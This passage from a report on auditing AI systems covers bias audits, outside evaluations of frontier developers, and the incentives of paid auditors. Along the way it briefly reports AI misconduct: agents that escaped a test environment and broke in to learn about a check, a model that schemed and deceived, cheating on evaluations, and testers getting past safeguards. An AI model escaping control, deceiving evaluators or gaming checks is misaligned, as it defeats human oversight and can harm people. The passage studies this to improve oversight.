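All three named companies improved greatly within about 15 months, and all had lower error rates than Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. This fits the idea that public naming prompts corrections, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They might have improved just as much from a worse start, or not at all. The comparison also covers only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. The named companies might have released better models anyway.

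Amazon objected that Raji and Buolamwini had not used the latest version of its software. A vendor can raise this objection to any audit of a changing product, which is another reason for a report to state the version and date. The figures describe software from 2017 and 2018 and don't show how current products perform.

Raji, Buolamwini and four colleagues warned in *Saving Face* (2020) that companies may improve only on the task that an audit tests. Software with a low error rate on photographs of politicians may still guess age less accurately for some people than for others, or fail on blurred security camera pictures. A low error rate also does not settle whether anyone should sell the software. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed a person's sex, which is a more complete remedy than lowering the error rate.

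The face-analysis companies had some reasons to act that X and Pornhub lack. The finding was a single number that customers could compare across suppliers, and outsiders could repeat the test without asking permission. Retraining a model also costs less than checking the age of every visitor to a website. These differences may explain why publicity seemed to work in one case and not the other, though nobody has tested this directly.

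### Closed on paper and retested

A company can close a finding by writing a policy, training its staff or marking a software ticket as done. An auditor who accepts this has confirmed that the company responded, but not that it fixed the problem. Many recommendations under the Digital Services Act encourage this kind of response because they call for clearer policies and better records. KPMG found that platforms had made short-term corrections to their content moderation, but that there was limited evidence these would last.

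Suppose the hiring vendor wants to close the earlier finding on night-shift jobs, where women's selection rate was 0.71 times men's. The vendor removes career breaks from the model's inputs, retrains the model and sends the auditor the new policy. The auditor first confirms that employers are using the retrained model. The auditor then repeats the original calculation on new applicants, because the engineers may have adjusted the model until it produced an acceptable ratio for the old ones. The auditor also checks whether another group now does worse.

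The retest needs more applicants than the vendor may expect. If the new model selects 40% of men and 34% of women, the ratio is 0.85, which looks like a pass.

| New applicants of each sex | Measured ratio | Range for the true ratio (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.85 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.90 |

With 500 of each sex, the true ratio could still be almost as low as before. The auditor should then report "correction made, effect not yet shown" and keep the finding open until enough people have applied. A small employer may never reach 5,000, so the vendor would have to pool night-shift applicants from several employers and check that the result is similar at each. The next retraining could also bring the gap back, so the vendor should keep calculating the night-shift ratio every month after the auditor closes the finding.

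## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

Retesting the hiring tool gives an employer little information about the licensed language model inside it, which the vendor's auditor usually cannot examine. A few organisations do examine the most capable models and the companies that train them, nearly always with the company's agreement.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

In a pre-release test, a developer gives an outside evaluator a nearly finished model, and the evaluator reports what the model can do, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company as well as the model. They list four kinds of risk to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or user data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check the company's claims and compare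 its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

An evaluation of a model can be accurate and still miss serious problems at the company that developed it. For example, an evaluator might test a model for three weeks and correctly report that it cannot run a cyberattack on its own. That report would be accurate even if the company's engineers had been using a stronger version for months, a thief could copy the weights, or the chief executive had overruled the safety team.

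Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three limits of testing only the final version of a model. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the controls around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo wants to work inside AI companies and would benefit if they accepted this argument, but the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports it. The OpenAI agents that carried out the attack escaped from a test environment inside OpenAI, so examining a finished product could not have prevented it.

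Tests of a single model can still change what a company releases. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo tested an early version, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing it. Anthropic released a later version after more training. The advice was useful because Apollo gave it before the model was finished.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

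Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Like the accountants' two levels of assurance, AALs depend on how much evidence the auditor gathers, but they also depend on how much the auditor has to rely on the company's own claims and how much of the company the audit covers.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
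|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly what a particular system is like, if that information is right | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public material and relies less on the company's statements | How well the company manages its risks overall | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
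| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and examines the full range of systems, processes and risks | The same, with more confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies enough independently to detect a company that sets out to deceive | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything material | Not yet feasible |

A careful AAL-1 report can still fail if the developer lies. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review found many cases of cheating but suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR's confidence that its results were not misleading also depended partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist". The published evaluation left out details of the checklist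 and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, though Lucas Sato of METR wrote that no redaction affected the conclusions.

Several of the paper's authors work for METR, Apollo and other evaluation organisations, and would gain from more demand for evaluations. Their judgement that existing work reaches only the lowest level is more credible because it is unflattering to their employers.

### Who does the work

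The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models with the developers' agreement. AISI reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, though this was getting harder. Between two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to get past the safeguards on biological weapons rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Outside testing can put people at risk, as when Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's security tests.

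METR has published the most about how it works with developers. Besides testing models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before release, it ran a pilot in February and March 2026 that was closer to a company audit, assessing the developers rather than any particular release. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations without permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It intends to repeat the pilot.

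The companies had no right to approve the final report, although METR had previously had to submit certain evaluation reports for approval. They could have their private information removed or anonymised, and METR noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have left the pilot without the public being told. Such an exit clause weakens any favourable report, because readers cannot know whether a company with worse results dropped out.

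### Two investigations inside companies

Later in 2026 METR carried out two investigations at developers' offices. One, at OpenAI, was about the Hugging Face attack, and MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises it. The other, at Anthropic, looked at how much AI is speeding up the development of new AI. METR's report on it is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives many of the details.

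| | OpenAI (published August 2026) | Anthropic (published November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | About 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work | Internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use; about 15 interviews |
| Time | Six days, over three visits | Eleven weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff |
| Payment | None | None, but free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis |
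| Developer's rights over the text | OpenAI could redact; METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing | Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Main finding | The agents broke in to learn about a check on their work that OpenAI never ran | Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before |

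METR and OpenAI agreed in advance on seven questions for the first investigation. This kept the work manageable in six days, but the investigation covered only one incident, so it cannot support a conclusion about OpenAI's safety in general.

METR's finding about Anthropic compares recent progress on well-defined tasks with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. METR based it largely on Anthropic's own combined benchmark score, which since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and called that guess very uncertain.

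Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion on how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Brundage and colleagues list this allocation among the information that auditors need, and an outsider can hardly estimate it from public sources. The investigation involved far more access and time than a typical test of one model. But it falls short of the broad audit that AAL-2 describes, because METR examined one question about the company and Anthropic could withdraw part of the work.

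### Checking a developer's own risk reports

METR has also reviewed the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose low risk. METR's task was to judge whether the argument holds, much as an accountant checks a company's figures instead of producing new ones.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions so that METR could judge what the public was missing. METR considered the redactions justified on balance. It acknowledged that its methods would not have worked if the developer had tried to game the review.

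The next year's reviews were more critical. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion about AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and its own earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

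METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The August report also shows why it helps to read the private version, since only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed out how their accounts of AI's effect on research speed differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have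 told readers more. The public statement was not false, and Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

### Duties under the EU's Code of Practice

All of these evaluations depended on the developer's consent. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, makes some outside testing a standing commitment for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

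For each risk, the company must have independent outside evaluators test the model in addition to its own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the risk and secure systems of their own, and must agree to protect confidential information. There are two exceptions:

- **The model is similarly safe or safer.** The company can skip the outside test if the new model poses no more of the risk in question than one it has already assessed and found acceptable.
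- **No qualified evaluator is available.** The company must have started looking early, for example with a public call for applicants. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, signatories must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Each signatory includes the evaluators' reports in its own report to the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows, or explains there why it used no evaluator.

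Both exceptions leave the first decision to the company. A developer that releases a slightly improved model every few weeks could call each one similar to the last, even though the changes add up. There is also a real shortage of evaluators. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. The AI Office can question how a company has used an exception, but the code does not make it responsible for choosing the evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the AI Act still applies to it.

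### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that US law go further than the safety frameworks California and New York already require. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require frontier developers to have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of their tests and risk reports.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", urging developers to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed that AI companies take outside evaluators into their offices so that others could verify a slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea.

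Six days later Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would provide evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has more to lose than METR from a report that frightens customers.

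METR's team followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and talking to several others, including Hugging Face. Six METR employees now have desks and laptops at Anthropic, which encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues in its risk teams. This guidance removes some of the uncertainty behind OpenAI's dispute with the safety researchers it dismissed.

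Anthropic does not pay METR. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* that METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, and gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies such as AISI. The same report notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to reassure investors about safety. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason both to invite evaluators in and to dislike bad news from them.

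OpenAI has moved more slowly. It let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that both companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators. But by mid-October, OpenAI had not announced a plan to embed any.

### The risk of familiarity

Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, shares Chiodo's worry that embedded evaluators will grow too friendly with the staff. She called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

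Anthropic compares having METR's staff inside the company to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison only partly answers the objection that embedded reviewers can grow too close to the people they review. Bank examiners face the same risk, but they work for an authority that the bank cannot send away, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them.

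METR's own disclosures give the objection some support. One member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. In the report on its four-company pilot, METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions, avoided comparing the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it couldn't firmly defend the claim and the claim wasn't central to the assessment.

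METR still published its doubts about Anthropic's warning threshold after months in the company's offices, so working closely with a developer does not always prevent criticism. The criticism might have been harsher, though, from people who did not need to be invited back. An evaluator who stayed outside would have avoided this problem but would never have seen the private risk report. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that access also needs to come with expertise and with tests that others can repeat. Repeatable tests would help with familiarity too, because a second team could check whether the first had been lenient.

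### The right to redact

Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from the evaluators' reports, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to remove such information has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects commercial and political interests to decide what the company removes.

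*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that, under the terms for METR, Anthropic cannot veto publication and may redact only within narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data or details of how it builds its models. METR may tell readers whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

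Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, since information can leak from evaluators. METR's *Updates* page records that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The report on Anthropic's research speed, published in November, was an early test of how redaction works in practice. METR could freely state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence for them. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation is plausible, because the missing material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what was holding research back, which competitors would want. But readers cannot tell whether every cut was necessary. METR noted that the public had to rely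 on its judgement more than was ideal, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

On 27 November Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full text of the safety report and an explanation by 4 December, according to Le Fil IA's *Le Parlement britannique exige la version non expurgée du rapport de sécurité* (2026). Brundage and colleagues propose that the public read a summary or redacted version, while the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators receive everything. A regulator could then check whether a redaction protected a trade secret or only the company's reputation, without revealing the secret to competitors.

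### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies added in December.

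| Layer | What the company should have | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitoring of what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, including whether they break into other systems | Plan and timetable by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Staff who check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems found | 31 December 2026 |
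| External auditor or evaluator | An independent outsider who assesses whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work |
| Board committee | Independent directors who receive reports from everyone above and make sure that problems are fixed | Companies aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The design resembles the three lines of defence that Schuett recommends, with an outside auditor added. It covers the company's controls as well as its finished models, so it is closer to a company audit than to a pre-release test. The board committee is also useful, because managers would find it harder to ignore an auditor who reports to independent directors.

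The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The deadlines let a company hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for its controls, so the auditor may have to agree on a scope before there are criteria to apply. The four layers direct the auditor's reports to the board and include no duty to publish them.

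Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company that hired a firm that had helped design its controls, agreed on a narrow scope and received a favourable report would have kept the same promise as one that gave a team with no ties to it months of access to staff and records. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent checks on the quality of auditors' work. Her firm would probably gain from rules that favour accredited auditors, and METR, which is not an accounting or certification firm, might find them harder to meet. But the accord does leave these terms undefined, so a company looking for an auditor before 31 December has to decide for itself what "independent" means.

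## Why payment by the developer can bias an audit

The White House accord lets each company hire whichever auditor it considers independent. Vendors of hiring software and large online platforms also choose and pay their own auditors. The argument that this makes audits too favourable has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The developer selects and pays the auditor.
2. The auditor wants this developer, or others, to hire it again.
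3. Outsiders cannot easily judge the quality of an audit.
4. Auditors' conclusions will therefore tend to favour developers.

The argument concerns a tendency across many audits and does not imply that any particular auditor lies. It also assumes that developers prefer a favourable report. That is usually true of a vendor that needs a report to close a sale, but may be false of one that wants to find faults before a rejected applicant sues over them.

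### How well the premises hold

An unpaid evaluator can come under some of the same pressure as a paid one, because the developer still chooses who audits it. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it works there only with Anthropic's consent, and it has admitted that its need for good relationships with developers has affected its judgement.

Auditors want repeat work most where audits recur every year, as they do in New York City and under the Digital Services Act. A university team that audits one company once has less future work to lose. But a commercial firm hired for a single audit still wants work from other vendors, who may ask how the last client fared.

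Most readers cannot judge an audit's quality because they see a conclusion and perhaps a summary, but not the tests. Even New York City's enforcement department missed most of the possible violations that the state's auditors later identified among companies with published bias audits. Corporate Compliance Insights describes buyers' trust in SOC 2 security reports as "implicit". In *Delve*, an anonymous account by customers of a compliance start-up, DeepDelver (2026) recalls that quite a few large companies never opened the SOC 2 report they received from the writer's company. Others asked for the evidence behind it, and the writer's company lost several sales because it had none to show.

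### When leniency pays

A simple calculation shows what the premises imply for an auditor who thinks only of money. Let *V* be the profit the auditor expects from future work for the vendor, and *q* the extra chance of losing that work after a critical report. Let *L* be the auditor's loss if somebody exposes a lenient report, and *p* the chance of exposure. Leniency pays when:

q × V > p × L

Suppose an auditor stands to earn $80,000 in profit from future audits for the hiring vendor, and a critical report makes the vendor 40 percentage points more likely to leave. Criticism then costs the auditor $32,000 on average. If being caught going easy on the vendor would cost the auditor $1 million, leniency is profitable only when the chance of being caught is below 3.2%. For a small auditor with $200,000 to lose, the threshold is 16%.

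Defenders of audits paid for by developers reply that auditors have a reputation to protect, which raises *L*. This argument is strongest for a large firm, since one vendor's fee is a small part of its income and a scandal could drive away many clients. It is weaker when reports stay confidential, because nobody can connect a lenient firm with its mistakes. A firm may also gain a reputation among vendors for being easy to satisfy, which brings in work.

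Legal liability also raises *L*. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, investors sued its auditor, KPMG. In August 2026, more than three years after the collapse, the judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied KPMG's motion to dismiss the claims (*In re SVB Financial Group Securities Litigation*, 2026). The ruling lets the claims proceed but does not establish that KPMG did anything wrong. Shareholders can rely on established securities law, but it is much less clear what claim a rejected job applicant would have against the auditor of a hiring tool, or how the applicant would learn that the audit was poor.

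Professional discipline works where a regulator can end an auditor's career. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of listed companies and can fine or bar them. It has its own enforcement division (Gibson Dunn, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update*, 2026). An accountant who signs a SOC 2 report can also lose their licence, but a consultancy that audits hiring software may not have one.

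Charging a fixed fee, payable whatever the auditor concludes, removes any reward under the current contract for passing the product. But it leaves *q* and *V* unchanged, because the vendor can still hire another auditor next year.

### Five routes of influence

A vendor that wants a favourable report has several ways to get one, most of which do not require tying the auditor's payment to the result.

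| Route | How the hiring vendor could use it | Would a ban on result-dependent fees stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a lenient auditor | Ask three firms whether they would pool warehouse and office jobs, and hire the one that would | No, because the firm earns the same whatever it concludes |
| Narrowing the scope | Leave out warehouse jobs, where women do worst | No |
| Selling advice as well as audits | Mention a large consulting contract that the auditor's firm could win next year | Only if someone can show that the contract was a reward for the result |
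| Softening drafts | Ask the auditor to replace "failed" with "could improve" | Partly: it stops a bonus or a withheld payment, but not the fear of losing the next audit |
| Withholding publication | Pay for a critical report and keep it confidential | No |

The Digital Services Act bans audit fees that depend on the result, but X was still free to replace its auditor FTI, which had criticised the company, with BDO.

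Two of these routes can bias the public record even if every auditor is honest. If three of ten honest auditors would pass a borderline tool, a vendor that hires one of those three gets a clean report without anyone changing a conclusion. Withholding failed audits also makes the public record look better. Suppose 100 vendors commission accurate audits, and 60 tools pass and 40 fail. If all 60 vendors whose tools passed publish their reports but only ten of the others do, readers see a pass rate of 86% (60 of 70) when the true rate is 60%.

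Selling advice to a vendor can also compromise an auditor who is not thinking about future income. If the auditor's colleagues designed the vendor's bias tests, finding those tests inadequate would mean criticizing the auditor's own firm.

### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence that changing these incentives changes what auditors report comes from an experiment with pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and the less polluting of these factories choose and pay a private firm to do it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of another system, carried out with the state's pollution regulator.

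The existing system had safeguards. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, a team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about $480 per audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

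The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them in the new system, and the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that firm.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
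- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants in the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

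| | Plant chooses and pays | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particle readings that back-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-check readings exceeded it. Auditors seem to have picked figures that would pass without looking suspiciously good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

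Nine audit firms worked in both groups in the first year, and 15 did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. This is evidence against the explanation that better auditors simply volunteered for the new system.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system, with most of the reduction in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The rise was small because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time when its inspectors found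 pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with less than 10% of the time when a plant was slightly over.

### Payment's share of the effect

Duflo and colleagues introduced assignment, central payment and back-checks together and also almost doubled the average fee, so the trial cannot separate the effects of these changes. Some auditors may have reported false readings because their clients wanted them to, and others because a $480 fee did not cover the cost of taking real ones.

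There is some evidence about the other parts. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but the researchers did not randomise that change. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants in the old system. This suggests that the risk of getting caught had its own effect, but Duflo and colleagues call the evidence tentative.

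They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing figures. With back-checks but no random assignment, auditors could still win business by being known as lenient. This is plausible economic reasoning, but the trial did not show it. To isolate the effect of payment, researchers would need one group of plants that chose and paid their auditors directly, and another that chose their auditors but paid through a common fund, with the same fees and checks in both. The Gujarat sample was too small to divide in this way.

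In January 2015, without waiting for such a test, the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work, according to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study.

### From factories to AI

A bias audit of the hiring tool resembles a Gujarat pollution audit. The audited company chooses and pays the auditor, the result is a number, and a second auditor could recalculate women's selection rate from the same records. A threshold such as 0.8 would also give an auditor an obvious target for the reported result.

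The comparison is weaker for audits of frontier developers. Honest auditors with the same evidence may disagree on whether a company manages its risks well, so a back-check could not easily show that an auditor had lied. An auditor may also need weeks to learn how the company works, which makes yearly random reassignment expensive. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated clients.

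Audits also differ in price. An auditor who charges enough to do the work, as Northeastern University did for its audit of pymetrics, has less reason to invent the results. Other fees may be too low to pay for real testing.

Honest reports also would not necessarily lead AI companies to correct their products. The dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator could close them, whereas an employer in New York can publish an accurate and terrible impact ratio without breaking the city's hiring law. The trial gives good reason to worry about audits that developers pay for in markets where nobody repeats the tests, but the 80% fall in false reports is not an estimate of what a similar reform would do for AI.

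### Evidence from credit ratings and company accounts

Some evidence comes from finance, where firms are larger and supervision is stricter. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Standard & Poor's charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging bond issuers instead. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares its ratings with those of Moody's, which was already charging issuers. Standard & Poor's had been giving the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did, but the gap disappeared after it began charging issuers. Its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

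This comes close to testing the effect of who pays, because the agency and its competitor were the same before and after. But it was not an experiment, and a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate, since Standard & Poor's might have been too harsh before.

Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and other debts. The agency's surveillance team judged the obligations more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

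Studies of company accounts give less support to the argument. An auditor who doubts that a client will survive the next year must say so in the report, which clients dislike. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam examined financially distressed US companies and found no significant link between an auditor's willingness to give this warning and the consulting or audit fees the client paid. They suggested that the threat of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the fees.

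This result is a serious problem for the claim that a larger fee always buys a more favourable report. It is weaker evidence about who should pay, because all the auditors were paid by their clients, and comparing large fees with small ones cannot show what they would have done if somebody else had hired them. The auditors also belonged to a profession whose members face lawsuits when a client fails. An auditor of AI products with no licence and no public record has weaker reasons to resist pressure from a client.

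### PwC's assessments of Facebook

An audit can produce a clean opinion even when a regulator has ordered it, as happened with Facebook. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), agreed in 2011 and made final in 2012, required the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. PwC carried out the assessments and gave Facebook a favourable verdict three times, according to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations*.

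The privacy group EPIC obtained a redacted copy of the 2017 assessment, in which PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked well enough to give reasonable assurance throughout the two years to February 2017. But by the time PwC wrote it, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the personal data of 87 million users (EPIC, 2018), and Facebook had known about the harvesting since 2015. David Vladeck, who signed the settlement as head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, called the Cambridge Analytica affair a "serious breach" of the settlement, according to CPO Magazine.

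The end of PwC's opinion helps to explain the contrast. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes the words "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion". PwC was judging Facebook's controls against a programme that Facebook's own managers had described. If that description did not require Facebook to find out what outside developers did with users' data, PwC need not have counted a failure to do so against Facebook.

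PwC's first assessment, in 2013, did include a caveat about the makers of phones and other devices, some of which could retrieve data even from users' friends who thought they had blocked such sharing. MLex argues that the FTC therefore could not claim that nobody had warned it. An auditor's caveat has little effect unless someone with the power to act follows it up.

The case doesn't establish that PwC changed its opinion to keep a client, though people often cite it as proof that companies can buy a clean report. An auditor with no interest in further work could have reached the same opinion by applying weak criteria. An investigator would need PwC's drafts, its correspondence with Facebook and a record of who proposed the scope to tell the two explanations apart.

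A later, more specific FTC order required Facebook to have a privacy programme covering ten areas and Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally every quarter. An independent assessment under that order reported gaps and weaknesses, according to MLex. This fits the view that better criteria produce more critical reports, though Facebook's programme and the political pressure on the company had also changed.

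### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, a start-up called Delve faced a more serious accusation, that audit reports for hundreds of its customers were based on little or no real testing. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 security certificates, and several of the customers that DeepDelver names sell AI products. The audit reports cover information security, not the behaviour of AI models, but SOC 2 is also half of the joint certification for AI agents that the AICPA and AIUC announced in October.

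DeepDelver analysed 494 SOC 2 reports from a leaked spreadsheet and found the same oddly worded sentence about security software in 493 of them. For 259 of the reports, the auditor had to test whether controls had worked over a period of months. All 259 stated that no customer had left, that no security incident had occurred, and that one control was not tested because there had been no significant change to key staff or their roles. Some of the files contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the customer had supplied a description of its business.

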